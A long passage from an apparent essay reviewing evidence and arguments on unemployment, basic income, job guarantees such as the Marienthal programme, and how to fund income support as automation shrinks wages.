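Researchers disagree about how much of the harm of unemployment comes from lost income. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men in the 1980s and concluded in 1998 that losing a job reduced life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. Other studies attribute a large share of the harm to lost income. The share probably depends on how generous unemployment benefits are and how much people had saved.

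Studies of retirement can help separate the effects of having no job from those of being unemployed. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became more satisfied with their lives. People who retired from a job showed little change in satisfaction on average. The simplest explanation is that retired people, unlike unemployed people, are doing what others expect at their age. In Marienthal, about half of the men who filled in time sheets gave their occupation as "unemployed", a label people no longer have once they retire.

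This is good evidence that part of the harm is social, but it doesn't show that a 25-year-old could be equally content without a job. Retired people have usually had a career, and many regard their pension as something they earned. They also no longer have to look for work, which could be a relief.

If being out of step with others causes much of the harm, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed British men felt less bad if their region had high unemployment or their partner was also out of work. But Daniel Oesch and Oliver Lipps, who followed people in Germany and Switzerland over many years, reported in 2013 that losing a job hurt just as much in regions with high unemployment. High regional unemployment is a limited test because even where one worker in five is unemployed, most people still have jobs and expect others to want one, and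 jobs are harder to find.

Jahoda and colleagues also suspected that despair might set in at a higher income in places where only some people lost their jobs, because those people would compare themselves with neighbours still at work. The early stages of automation could therefore be harder on people than the later ones. The first people to lose their jobs permanently would live among others who still had careers, whereas people born after most jobs had gone might not expect to have one.

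### One day of work a week

If jobs are good for people, a small amount of work might be enough. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a survey that followed about 85,000 people in the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2018. It compared each person's mental health at times with and without a job, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as temperament, and it adjusted for changes in household income and health.

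Kamerāde and colleagues found that unemployed men who started working up to eight hours a week improved by 1.1 points on a 36-point mental health scale, while those who started working 36 to 40 hours improved by 1.8. The gains for women were 0.9 and 1.2 points. Among people who already had jobs, they found no number of hours that was clearly best. They concluded that about one day of work a week is enough, on average, to get the mental health benefits of employment.

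However, men who had been outside the labour force, for instance because of illness or caring for family, showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours. Unemployed women became clearly more satisfied with their lives only at 20 to 24 hours. Few people work as little as eight hours, so the estimates for that group are imprecise. People who take such jobs may also have started to feel better for other reasons, although Kamerāde and colleagues found little sign that earlier well-being predicted later hours.

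The result fits poorly with the part of Jahoda's theory about routine, because working one day a week leaves the other six without a timetable. But one day is enough to give people colleagues and an answer when someone asks what they do. They may also have chosen the job for its short hours. *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-Being and Mental Health*, a follow-up from the same project, found that people who worked short hours often said they did so because they wanted freedom and autonomy.

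Kamerāde and colleagues consider sharing out working hours a better policy than a basic income. The two could also be combined, and would probably have to be if people worked only eight hours a week, since at 20 an hour they would earn just 160.

### Did cash make people happier?

The German trial, which paid €1,200 a month, produced the largest gains in well-being. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues surveyed recipients and the control group every six months while the payments lasted. Their paper, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (2025), reports that the payments raised an overall index of mental health and well-being by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to above about 65 percent of it. Recipients were less stressed, more satisfied with their lives and more likely to feel that their lives had a purpose.

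Recipients spent about 1.3 more hours a week with friends and probably slept longer. They saved more than a third of the money and gave 7 to 8 percent of it to charity, family or friends. Their gain in satisfaction with their income faded by about half during the trial, as one would expect if they were getting used to the extra income, but the other gains mostly held steady. Eighteen months after the last payment, the overall gain was still 0.36 standard deviations.

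These are people's own ratings, and disappointment could have lowered them in the control group, whose members were among more than two million applicants and knew what they had missed. Bohmann and colleagues found little sign that this explained the results, since mental health in the control group barely changed. The gain in purpose is less certain, because about half of it came from a decline in the control group and it is only weakly significant without adjusting for differences that existed before the payments began. The researchers did not list these survey measures in their public plan for the trial, but they chose the questions before anyone received money and report all of them.

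OpenResearch's American trial, which paid $1,000 a month, had a very different result. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that stress fell by almost a tenth of a standard deviation in the first year, but the benefit had gone by the second. Over the whole trial, they can rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations. The German estimate for mental health alone, 0.31, is about eleven times that limit. Physical health did not improve either, though recipients visited dentists and hospitals more often. In a later version of the paper, they also report that the payments had no effect on the health of children in the household.

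Other American trials have had mixed results:

- Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health*, found that $333 a month for four years did not improve the mental health of mothers on low incomes.
- In Stockton, California, Evidence for Action's *SEED Fact Sheet* (2023) reports several clear benefits in the first year. Some were no longer statistically significant in the second, when the pandemic had begun.
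- A trial among Black women in Georgia, described in *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), found less mental distress and better sleep after both one and two years.

#### Why the German and American results differ

The difference between the effects of the two large payments is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the low end of the plausible range for the effect on mental health in Germany, about 0.16 standard deviations, is well above the high end of the American range.

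Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that the German recipients lived alone and could decide for themselves how to spend the money. The American households averaged three people, so $1,000 came to about $333 each. The payments to mothers were smaller still and also had to support a family. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing both sets of results. If it is right, Americans in the trial who lived alone should have gained much more than the rest.

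Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so recipients could spend more of the money on things they enjoyed. The Americans were poorer, and many were single parents. They took on higher rents and debt payments, which Miller and colleagues suggest may have caused stress as the end of the cash payments approached. A permanent income would not cause that worry. But the gain had already disappeared in the second year, when many months of cash payments remained.

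Bohmann and colleagues also point out that employment fell among recipients in the American trial but not in the German one, so some Americans may have lost the benefits of having a job. This can explain very little of the gap between the two trials' results. Even if leaving work reduced a person's mental health by one standard deviation, a 4.1-percentage-point fall in employment would lower the average by only 0.04 standard deviations.

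#### People who had no job

The German recipients mostly kept their jobs, so their gains show what a secure income can add to a job but provide little evidence about whether it can replace one. The Finnish experiment is more relevant to that question because everyone in it was unemployed at the start.

Finnish recipients of a basic income reported better mental health and fewer money problems than the control group. However, only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the control group answered the survey, according to Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health. People who were pleased with the basic income may have been more willing to reply. Minna Ylikännö, one of the researchers, said the study could not show for certain that the basic income caused the difference.

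Official records avoid this problem because they cover people who ignored the survey. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* used them to show that recipients took fewer psychiatric drugs and made fewer visits to primary care for mental health during the two-year experiment. These effects largely faded afterward.

Recipients who stayed unemployed got about the same amount of money as before, and the main change was that it came without conditions. The improvement therefore gives some support to Fryer's view that loss of control is part of what makes unemployment harmful. However, recipients' disposable income rose on average, which may also have helped. The experiment also does not show that they became as content as people with jobs.

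### What would replace the value of work?

Philosophers who discuss the end of jobs disagree partly about whether the good things in work depend on a wage. In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. They argue that a just society must care about who gets these goods as well as who gets the money. One reason they give is that most people have to work for a living and so have few chances to find these goods elsewhere.

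That reason would no longer apply if people had a sufficient basic income. A volunteer lifeboat crew offers all four goods without a wage, and more people could join one if they did not need a job. But the crew's contribution depends on sailors needing people to rescue them. If machines rescued sailors faster and more safely, the volunteers could still practise their skills and enjoy each other's company, but they would no longer be saving lives.

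In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher welcomes the end of jobs and argues that societies should hasten the automation of work. He thinks paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, because it puts them under an employer's power, distributes its rewards unfairly and takes over the rest of their lives. Improving individual workplaces wouldn't solve these problems, he says, because they come from the way labour markets work.

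Much of this is an argument against having to work, and optional employment would address it without abolishing jobs. A person who can afford to quit has much less to fear from a boss. Danaher could reply that employers would still set the terms of any job worth having, and that people would still compete for the status such jobs bring.

Danaher is more worried about what automation would do outside the workplace. If machines also make scientific discoveries and solve social problems, people may become passive recipients of the benefits. He would prefer a life built around games and other invented challenges, in which people can develop skills and form friendships even though little depends on the outcome. Critics find such a life trivial, but many people already care more about a sport or a choir than about their job, and few people think a chess player is wasting time because a computer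 plays better.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes a world in which machines have taken people's jobs from one in which almost no human effort is useful for anything. In the first, people could fill their days with exercise, study and bringing up children. In the second, a drug could provide the benefits of exercise, a machine could put knowledge straight into someone's brain, and a robot might be a better parent. Advice to retire and take up a hobby would not help much in the second world if the hobby was worthwhile partly for what it achieved.

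Bostrom argues that much of what makes life good would remain without jobs. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves goals that require effort, as a mountaineer does by climbing instead of taking a helicopter. And some purposes come from other people and can't be handed to a machine. If a grandmother wants her grandson to visit, a robot that looks and talks like him won't satisfy her.

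This last kind of purpose comes closest to the feeling of being needed that many people get from work. To have it, a person needs relatives, friends or a community who want something from them in particular, and an income cannot guarantee that. People whose only regular company is at work could lose the most.

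## Should the income depend on working or contributing?

Most people accept that a society should support those who cannot work. Many object to paying people who could work and choose not to, because others then have to work more to support them. This objection is serious while production depends on human labour, but it loses most of its force if machines take over production. Two alternatives are meant to address it in the meantime: a participation income, which pays people for many kinds of contribution, and a job guarantee.

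### The case against paying surfers

The philosopher John Rawls gave the debate its standard example in 1988, when he wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. The anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013) reprints his reasoning along with the main replies. Rawls treated free time as a benefit, like income. If the standard working day is eight hours, someone who does no work has eight extra hours of leisure. Rawls suggested counting those hours as equal in value to everything the worst-off full-time worker gets. The surfer is then no worse off than that worker and so has no claim to public money. But Rawls added that a society that counts leisure this way must make sure people can generally find worthwhile work.

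The political theorist Jon Elster called a universal payment "a recipe for the exploitation of the industrious by the lazy". Supporters answer that anyone who envies the idle is free to join them. Elster replied that this ignores people who choose to work for what they can buy, but would prefer a 40-hour week to the 50 hours they have to work because of the taxes. He also imagined workers muttering, "What if everyone did that?" Robert van der Veen, who had defended the payment with Philippe Van Parijs, pointed out that if the payment is sustainable, enough people choose to work to prevent the collapse these workers fear. This answers the workers' question, but not the objection about longer hours.

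Stuart White's 1997 version of this objection is the most careful. White argues that people who willingly share in what a cooperating society produces owe it a reasonable contribution in return, if they are able to make one. The contribution need not be worth as much as what they receive. A cleaner and a surgeon who make a similar effort both meet this obligation, and a disabled person may owe less or nothing. White's objection therefore does not depend on work being good for people or on the poor deserving to be poor.

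### Van Parijs on jobs as scarce assets

Van Parijs answered Rawls in a 1991 article, "Why Surfers Should Be Fed". He begins with two equally talented people, Crazy, who wants a high income, and Lazy, who prefers leisure. Each has an equal claim to the available land. If Lazy lets Crazy farm his half, Crazy owes him rent, and Lazy is living on his own share of the land rather than on Crazy's effort. The same reasoning applies to inherited wealth, but he estimated that bequests and gifts came to only 10 to 15 percent of national income, too little to pay everyone an adequate income.

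Van Parijs therefore turned to jobs. Employers often pay more than they need to, because well-paid staff work harder to keep their jobs or because replacing them is expensive. At those wages, more people want jobs than can have them. Those who have one gain from the scarcity, and economists call this gain an employment rent. Van Parijs argues that everyone has an equal claim to scarce jobs, just as they do to scarce land, so jobholders should share the rent with everyone else.

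Suppose 100 equally skilled people want work, but employers offer only 80 jobs, at 40,000 a year. If pay fell to 25,000, employers would hire all 100. Each jobholder therefore gains 15,000 from the shortage of jobs. Taxing all of that gain would raise 1.2 million, enough to pay all 100 people 12,000 each. A jobholder would end up with 37,000, still 25,000 more than someone without a job.

Nobody can measure the rent in every job, so Van Parijs would tax earnings in general. He thinks the rents are large even when unemployment is low, because many people in bad jobs would take better ones at the pay those jobs now offer.

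The argument works well for the 20 people in the example who want a job and cannot get one, but less well for the surfer. In a summary published by BIEN, David Piachaud of the London School of Economics objects that Van Parijs overlooks the difference between voluntary and involuntary unemployment. A surfer who would have turned the job down loses nothing when someone else takes it.

Gijs van Donselaar made a related objection with an example about land. Suppose an island has four plots, and Lazy wants to farm one while Crazy wants to farm three. If each owns two, Lazy can charge Crazy for a plot that Lazy does not want to use. Crazy would be better off if Lazy did not exist, while Lazy would be worse off without Crazy. Van Donselaar calls this relationship parasitic. But if two sisters inherit a farm, few people would call one of them a parasite for selling her half and moving to the city.

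White has a better objection. He accepts that everyone may claim a share of the land's value without working, because nobody made the land. But jobs and the pay that comes with them exist only because people cooperate, so it seems fair to ask those who want a share of that pay to be willing to take part. Van Parijs's argument therefore gives good support to a small unconditional payment funded from natural resources, and to generous payments for people who are looking for work, but it gives the surfer a much weaker claim on other people's wages.

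### Widerquist on the power to refuse

Widerquist argued in a 1999 article that the existing economy already violates reciprocity. In 1500, a person with no home or job in Manhattan could build a cabin and fish in the Hudson, but in 2000 someone in the same position could not legally put up a shack. Now that other people own all the land, anyone without property has to work for an owner or go hungry, while people with enough property can live without working. The rule that those who do not work shall not eat therefore applies only to people without enough property. A government could apply it to everyone by making rich owners do 40 hours of community service a week, but Widerquist expects most people to find that draconian. A basic income would instead free everyone from the rule.

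Widerquist also argues that workers gain from being able to refuse a job. People who must take whatever work they can find accept low pay. If some of them live on a basic income instead, employers have to offer the rest more, and low-paid workers may gain more from the higher wage than they lose to the tax. Widerquist accepts that highly paid workers would probably lose.

Widerquist's argument about land does not fully justify an income without work. People who lost access to land lost the chance to support themselves without a boss, but doing so had always taken effort, and the person in Manhattan in 1500 still had to fish. The argument about refusal is stronger because it gives many workers a reason of their own to want the payment, but it does not favour a basic income over every alternative. *Basic Income and Job Guarantee* (Kasy, 2025) notes that a guaranteed job can also improve the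 bargaining position of the worst-off workers, who could leave a bad employer for it.

### If idleness burdened nobody

All versions of the objection assume that some people must work more, or get less for their work, because someone else chooses not to work. If machines did nearly everything, that would no longer be true. The taxes that paid for the income would fall mainly on the owners of machines, who would not need to work either. They might object to the taxes, but they could not complain that the idle were living off their labour.

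White's own argument allows for this. He imagines five people who live on an island for ten years, build machines and then die, leaving the island to five newcomers. White thinks each newcomer can claim an equal share of the machines without working, because nobody now alive made them. In 1997 he did not expect this exception to pay for much. It would matter far more if labour earned only 5 percent of income, as in the last row of the simplified model used earlier. Even then it would not cover everything, because some of the people who designed or paid for the machines would still be alive and could expect a reward.

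Rawls was willing to count leisure as a benefit only where people could generally find worthwhile work. Someone whom nobody will hire has free time but did not choose it.

Automation would also change the replies. With hardly any jobs, there would be few employment rents to share, and Van Parijs would have to rely on land and inherited wealth, where his case is strongest. Widerquist's power to refuse work would be worth little, because employers would need hardly any workers. But his complaint about property would become more serious, since people who could not sell their labour would have no way to get a share of what others own.

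The objection could be hardest to answer during the transition. Suppose machines do nine-tenths of the work, and nurses and electricians go to their jobs while most of their neighbours stay at home. High pay would partly compensate them. White could still criticise a neighbour who was able to train as a nurse and refused, but not one who lacked the ability or could not get a place on a course. Russell's 1918 plan, with a basic amount for everyone and more for those willing to work, would suit such a period fairly well.

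### Atkinson's participation income

Some philosophers accept that a basic income is somewhat unfair and support it anyway. According to Widerquist and colleagues, Brian Barry thought the benefits of a subsistence-level payment outweighed the unfairness. White replied that this is a good defence only if no other policy offers the same benefits more fairly. He suggested, among other things, limiting the unconditional income to a few years. On top of ordinary benefits, each person could draw up to £20,000 over a working life, and no more than £8,000 in any one year, without giving a reason.

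The economist Tony Atkinson proposed a different compromise in 1996. His participation income would go to individuals without a means test, but only if they took part in society in some recognised way. Employees and self-employed people would qualify, along with people who were ill, disabled, past the minimum retirement age, or unemployed and available for work. People could also qualify through approved education or training, approved voluntary work, or caring for children or for elderly or disabled dependants. Atkinson wanted the income to supplement social insurance and reduce the number of people on means-tested benefits. He included the condition mainly for political reasons. Basic income had supporters in every British party but had never come close to becoming law, and he thought the lack of any requirement was what held it back.

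Critics, including Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton, think the condition would be very hard to administer. A government already knows who has a job or a pension, but not who spends three afternoons a week with a frail neighbour or how many hours a volunteer put in. Officials would also have to decide which activities to approve. Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott described this difficulty when discussing grants that young people could spend only on worthy projects. Opening a hair salon would probably count as starting a business, but becoming a street musician might not. Divinity school would count as education, but a stay in a Buddhist monastery might count as travel.

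If the checks were loose, Rawls's surfer could sign up with a beach-cleaning charity and keep surfing, and the scheme would in effect be a basic income with more administration. Strict checks would be expensive and intrusive, and would exclude people who contributed a lot but could not prove it. Atkinson conceded that some people would miss out and that others would change their behaviour just to qualify.

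Automation would make the problem worse. An unemployment office can test whether someone is available for work by offering them a job. If it had few jobs to offer, nearly anyone could qualify by claiming to be available. The government would then have to either drop the condition or require some other approved activity, which would leave officials judging how most of the population spent its time.

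### The job guarantee in Marienthal

A government that offers everyone a job does not need to judge what else they do. It also meets Rawls's condition, because anyone who wants to contribute can. The best test of this policy in a rich country took place in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal, where researchers had studied mass unemployment in the 1930s. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluate the programme, which they helped the regional employment service design.

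From October 2020 to March 2024, the service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants had to attend about eight weeks of preparation. They could turn down the job itself without losing their benefits, but nobody who received an offer did. Some went to ordinary employers, and the service paid the full cost of employing them for three months and two-thirds of it for another nine. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they did carpentry, sewing, gardening and building renovation. The service fitted the work to each person's health, skills and family duties. A 60-year-old man who had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years documented the history of Marienthal for the local museum. Full-time pay was about €1,500 a month, the minimum under Austrian collective agreements.

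#### Results for participants

Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs with similar backgrounds and chose at random which member of each pair would start first. The second group started four months later. In February 2021, when only the first group had begun its jobs, they compared the two:

| Outcome | First group | Second group, still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days in employment since the start | 53% | 6% |
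| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 |
| Economic security (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Benefits of work (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Social status (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The "benefits of work" score comes from a questionnaire based on Marie Jahoda's theory of what a job provides besides money, but it also includes questions about financial strain, which any extra income would relieve. Of the non-financial parts, only recognition by other people clearly improved. Scores for routine, social contact and shared purpose also rose, but about 20 people in each group answered the survey, so these gains could be due to chance. Participants reported greater well-being but no clear reduction in anxiety or depression.

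The jobs made no difference to how the two groups rated their social status. A year later, when both groups had started work, participants rated their status at 0.61, while long-term unemployed people in similar towns rated theirs at 0.47. Kasy and Lehner suggest that status had already risen among people who knew a job was coming. That may be right, but only 30 percent of the people they contacted in the other towns answered the survey that year, compared with 77 percent in Gramatneusiedl, so the two sets of respondents may have differed in other ways.

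#### Results for the town

Kasy and Lehner measured the effect on the whole town by comparing it with a "synthetic" Gramatneusiedl, a weighted average of similar places, as Jones and Marinescu did for Alaska. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to this comparison, to under 1 percent of the working-age population. None of 25 similar municipalities had as large a fall.

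Total unemployment fell by about one point, but this result is less certain because roughly three in ten of the other municipalities did at least as well without a programme. Kasy and Lehner found no systematic rise in short-term unemployment, which would have been a sign that guaranteed jobs were replacing ordinary ones.

Over three and a half years, participants were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people in other towns. Nearly all the difference came from subsidised jobs, although participants also spent 29 more days in unsubsidised ones. The programme raised public spending on each person from €850 to €1,092 a month. The extra cost up to the end of 2022 was €388 a month, almost exactly what participants gained in income.

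#### Could a whole country do this?

Kasy says the main doubt about the programme is whether it could be scaled up. A town can find a museum that needs an archivist or a mayor with land for a vegetable garden, but a national scheme would have to find suitable work for hundreds of thousands of people and would be much more likely to compete with private gardeners and carpenters. Counsellors in Gramatneusiedl also knew each participant personally. A parallel study by sociologists in Vienna concluded that people benefited only if the work had a purpose and suited their circumstances, which a large bureaucracy may not be able to ensure. The programme also ran during the pandemic and its aftermath, so the results may not apply where employers are short of staff.

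### Would guaranteed jobs keep their value?

The Marienthal jobs were worth something to the people who held them even though the social enterprise relied on public money. Its employees felt more respected than people who were waiting to start. This is encouraging for a future in which few people could earn a living in the market.

But the enterprise produced things that people used, and nobody else was about to provide them better and more cheaply. Residents picked the vegetables, and an animal therapy centre could take more children because two participants looked after its animals and garden. If a robot could do the gardening overnight, the gardeners would have good company but, like the lifeboat crew in the previous section, little reason to think anyone needed them. Recognition was the non-financial benefit with the clearest evidence. Jobs in which people want human company, such as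 helping elderly residents through the day, would probably keep more of their value than carpentry.

A government could protect guaranteed jobs by barring machines from doing them. The workers would know this, and some would feel that the state was giving them work just to keep them busy. Kasy lists meaningless activity among the possible drawbacks of any job guarantee.

The trial cannot show how much participants valued the work apart from the pay, because the waiting group had about €390 a month less and nobody received the same money without a job. Kasy and Lehner think the extra income is unlikely to explain gains this large. But the German trial found that cash alone could improve well-being considerably, though its payment was three times as large. The full take-up doesn't separate the two either, because anyone who accepted a job got both the work and a higher income.

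Kasy raises the possibility of combining a universal basic income with a job guarantee. Everyone would have enough to live on, so people would take a guaranteed job only if they wanted the work or some extra money. The combination would suit an automated economy better than a job guarantee alone, which would make people without property work for an income that machines could provide.

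## Who would pay once wages shrink?

While most people earn good wages, a government can pay for a basic income by taxing those wages. If machines did most of the work, their owners would receive most of the income, and the money for a basic income would have to come from those owners. A government could tax what owners spend, tax their capital, or own some of the machines itself.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

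The United States had about 267 million adults in 2024. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would have cost $3.2 trillion, or 11 percent of GDP, which is the benchmark in Nayebi's *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025). All American taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP (Korinek and Lockwood, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, 2026), so they would have to rise by more than two-fifths to cover the payments.

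That is the gross cost, and much of the money would go back to the people who paid it. Personal income is about 80 percent of GDP, so a flat tax of just under 14 percent on it would cover the payment. Each adult would receive $12,000, while the tax would be about $6,900 on an income of $50,000 and $27,500 on an income of $200,000. An adult would break even at an income of about $87,000.

The net cost is the total that people above the break-even point lose, which equals the total that people below it gain. It was a quarter of the gross cost in Chang and colleagues' model and about half in Harvey's estimate. Applying those proportions here would give a net cost of $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, or roughly 3 to 5 percent of GDP.

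Replacing existing benefits would reduce the cost further, but at the expense of the people who now receive them. If the payment replaced $500 billion of other cash benefits, the government would need $2.7 trillion of new money instead of $3.2 trillion. Someone who now gets $9,000 in benefits would be only $3,000 better off, and a pensioner on $24,000 would lose half.

### Why a tax on wages would fail

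This arithmetic assumes that incomes stay as they are. Suppose instead that machines take over more of the work and a government pays for the whole basic income by taxing wages. The table uses the simplified, 100-worker version of Korinek and Suh's model and starts with a payment worth 11 percent of output.

| Machines | Tasks only people can do | Labour share | Tax on wages if the payment never rises | Tax on wages if the payment stays at 11% of output |
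|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40% | 57% | 19% | 19% |
| 300 | 10% | 25% | 39% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 56% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 5% | 39% | 231% |

In the last row, a wage tax cannot fund a payment that keeps pace with output, because the payment would cost more than twice what all the workers earn. A payment that never rises looks affordable, but by then its share of output has fallen below 2 percent. It would not help the workers either, because they all earn the same in this model and each would pay 0.39 in tax and get 0.39 back. A wage tax only moves money between people who live on wages, and takes nothing from the owners of the 2,000 machines.

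People would also work less as the tax rose. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that, if the amount of capital stays fixed, a tax on labour can raise at most a share *s* ÷ (1 + *εs*) of output, where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly hours worked respond to take-home pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 44 percent of output when the labour share is 57 percent, 18 percent when the labour share is 20 percent, and 5 percent when the labour share is 5 percent. A government that relied on taxing wages would run short of money for schools and hospitals as well as for a basic income.

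### A basic income that workers pay for

Taxing wages can do damage long before the labour share collapses. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*, simulate the American economy over several generations. People in their model study, work, save and retire, and parents spend money on their children's skills and give them money as adults. The government pays every adult $8,000 a year in 2000 prices, on top of existing benefits, and raises taxes on labour to fund it.

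In the paper's August 2022 revision, the payment initially costs 18 percent of GDP, and the average tax on an extra dollar of earnings rises by 29 percentage points at once. People work less and save less. In the long run the economy has 27 percent less capital and produces 20 percent less. Because there is less income to tax, the tax rate rises by another 6 percentage points over time.

Inequality in after-tax income falls by half, but most people are worse off. On average, adults alive when the policy begins suffer a loss equivalent to a 6 percent cut in their consumption, although the quarter with the lowest skills gain slightly. For people born after the economy has fully adjusted, the loss is equivalent to a 22 percent cut. Their parents have invested 11.5 percent less in their skills and given them about a third less money, and they start work in a poorer economy.

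Daruich and Fernández also test whether automation would strengthen the case for the payment by raising the risk that workers lose their jobs. Adults at the time of the change then lose slightly less from the policy, because they had no chance to prepare and the payment cushions them. Later generations lose more, because fewer workers are left to pay the tax. If 15 percent of jobs disappear over 24 years, their loss grows from 22 to about 31 percent.

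This is a serious warning against funding a large basic income from wages during partial automation. It is much less informative about full automation, which Daruich and Fernández did not design their model to study. In the model, capital's share of income is fixed, so the owners of machines never become the main source of revenue.

Three of their other results help to explain the losses:

- The payment is large. At 18 percent of GDP it would be worth nearly $20,000 per adult in 2024. But even an extra $100 a year causes small losses in the model, so size is only part of the explanation.
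- Much of the harm comes from lost investment. If the stock of capital and the interest rate stay fixed, as they might if foreign savers made up any shortfall, adults at the time gain on average and the loss to later generations shrinks to about 4 percent.
- The choice of tax matters even more. If a tax on consumption pays for the same income, every generation gains on average. Daruich and Fernández attribute this to the lighter reliance on taxing labour, however, and find that the gain would be larger without the basic income.

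Savings on administration make little difference. Even saving the cost of every federal employee would leave the policy far short of a net benefit.

Luduvice also models a generous basic income funded by a consumption tax, and finds that output and employment fall while average welfare rises. The model omits parents' investment in their children, which accounts for much of the long-run harm in the other model. In *Well-designed UBI can make automation welfare-improving for all US workers*, Benzell and Ye use another model and find that a basic income can make automation benefit every age and skill group in developed countries.

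### Taxing what owners spend

Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting taxes from pay to consumption as labour's share of income falls. The Brookings Institution discloses that Korinek has an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic, though the company had no input into the analysis.

Suppose a consumption tax adds 25 percent to every price. A machine owner who spends 100 gets goods worth 80. If the owner invests the 100 for a year at 5 percent, the resulting 105 buys goods worth 84, which is still 5 percent more. The tax leaves the return on investing unchanged. A 20 percent tax on income from capital would lower that return to 4 percent, giving owners less reason to build new machines. Owners still pay the consumption tax when they spend their wealth.

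Recipients of a basic income would pay a consumption tax too. Someone who spends all of a $12,000 payment would get goods worth $9,600 before tax, so the government would have to pay $15,000 to provide what $12,000 buys now. A sudden increase in the tax would also hit retired people whose savings came from wages that had already been taxed. Very high rates would encourage people to buy on the black market or, with more free time, to cook and mend things at home.

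Several proposals would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, or the services of robots. Korinek and Lockwood would apply such taxes only when a household buys the service. If a factory had to pay them as well, the tax would discourage it from using a cheaper way of making things. (Some economists want to discourage automation for a time, which is a separate purpose.)

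A consumption tax raises little revenue if the owners of capital consume little. A few very rich people can spend only a small part of a vast fortune on themselves, and they or their AI systems might invest almost all of it in more chips and robots. At that stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital itself, and they compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree.

Suppose AI capital starts at 1,000 and grows 20 percent a year before tax, reaching 1,200 after the first year. A 4 percent annual levy then takes 48 and leaves 1,152, so revenue grows by about 15 percent a year. An 11 percent levy takes 132 at first, but its revenue grows by only about 7 percent a year. After about 14 years, the lower rate raises more revenue each year.

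In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4 percent. If people are less willing to wait for rapid growth to make them rich, as most evidence suggests, the best tax rate in this example is about 11 percent. Both figures assume that a government could still tax whoever controlled all of the economy's capital, which may be harder than choosing the rate.

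Taxes on land, radio spectrum and monopoly profits do less harm, since a tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. But they could not raise enough on their own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that income from natural resources is less than 5 percent of total income. Taxing away all of that income would pay for less than half of the $12,000.

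### Why chips could earn more than software

Growiec and colleagues ask which kind of capital would be worth taxing. They separate physical capital, which includes chips and robots, from the AI software that runs on it, and follow the income of each in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Physical capital | Human work | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Settles at a stable share | Receives the rest | Falls towards zero |
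| AI fully automates some essential tasks | Settles at a stable share | Receives the rest | May rise for longer, then falls towards zero |
| AI can do every essential task | Rises towards 100% | Falls towards zero | May rise sharply, then falls towards zero |

The reasoning is that income goes to whatever is scarce. A company can copy a program onto every available chip at almost no cost, but somebody has to manufacture each chip. As long as some essential tasks need people, people are scarce and well paid. Once AI can do all of those tasks, the economy can grow only as fast as it builds chips and robots, and their owners collect nearly all the income.

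A tax on physical capital keeps its base in every scenario, while the base of a tax on AI software eventually shrinks to almost nothing. In the short run, however, a tax on AI software could reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital, because a handful of companies own the leading AI models.

This is compatible with Korinek and Lockwood's support for taxing tokens at an earlier stage, because the two papers concern different taxes. Suppose a household pays 100 for an AI service, of which 95 covers chips and electricity and 5 goes to the owner of the software. A 20 percent tax on the price raises 20, while a 20 percent tax on the software owner's income raises 1. Even if software became almost free, the first tax would keep its base because the household would still pay for chips and electricity.

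The forecast for software also depends on competition. A company with a model that nobody could match could keep charging a high price, however cheaply it could make copies. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market power out of their framework, so their result supports taxing chips and robots in the long run but does not guarantee that software profits will disappear.

### Does an equal payment reduce inequality?

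Growiec and colleagues also claim that a basic income on its own is "neutral for inequality", because adding the same sum to everyone's income does not change how far apart incomes are. In a footnote they concede that the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, would be "slightly affected".

Two people with incomes of 10 and 90 have a Gini coefficient of 0.4. If each receives another 50, their incomes rise to 60 and 140, and the coefficient halves to 0.2. The gap between them is still 80, but it matters less when the poorer person has 60 instead of 10.

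The claim is wrong even by the paper's own measure, which divides each income by the average before calculating the variance. The two people start with 0.2 and 1.8 times the average, a variance of 0.64. After the payment, they have 0.6 and 1.4 times the new average, a variance of 0.16. The paper doesn't account for the payment also raising the average.

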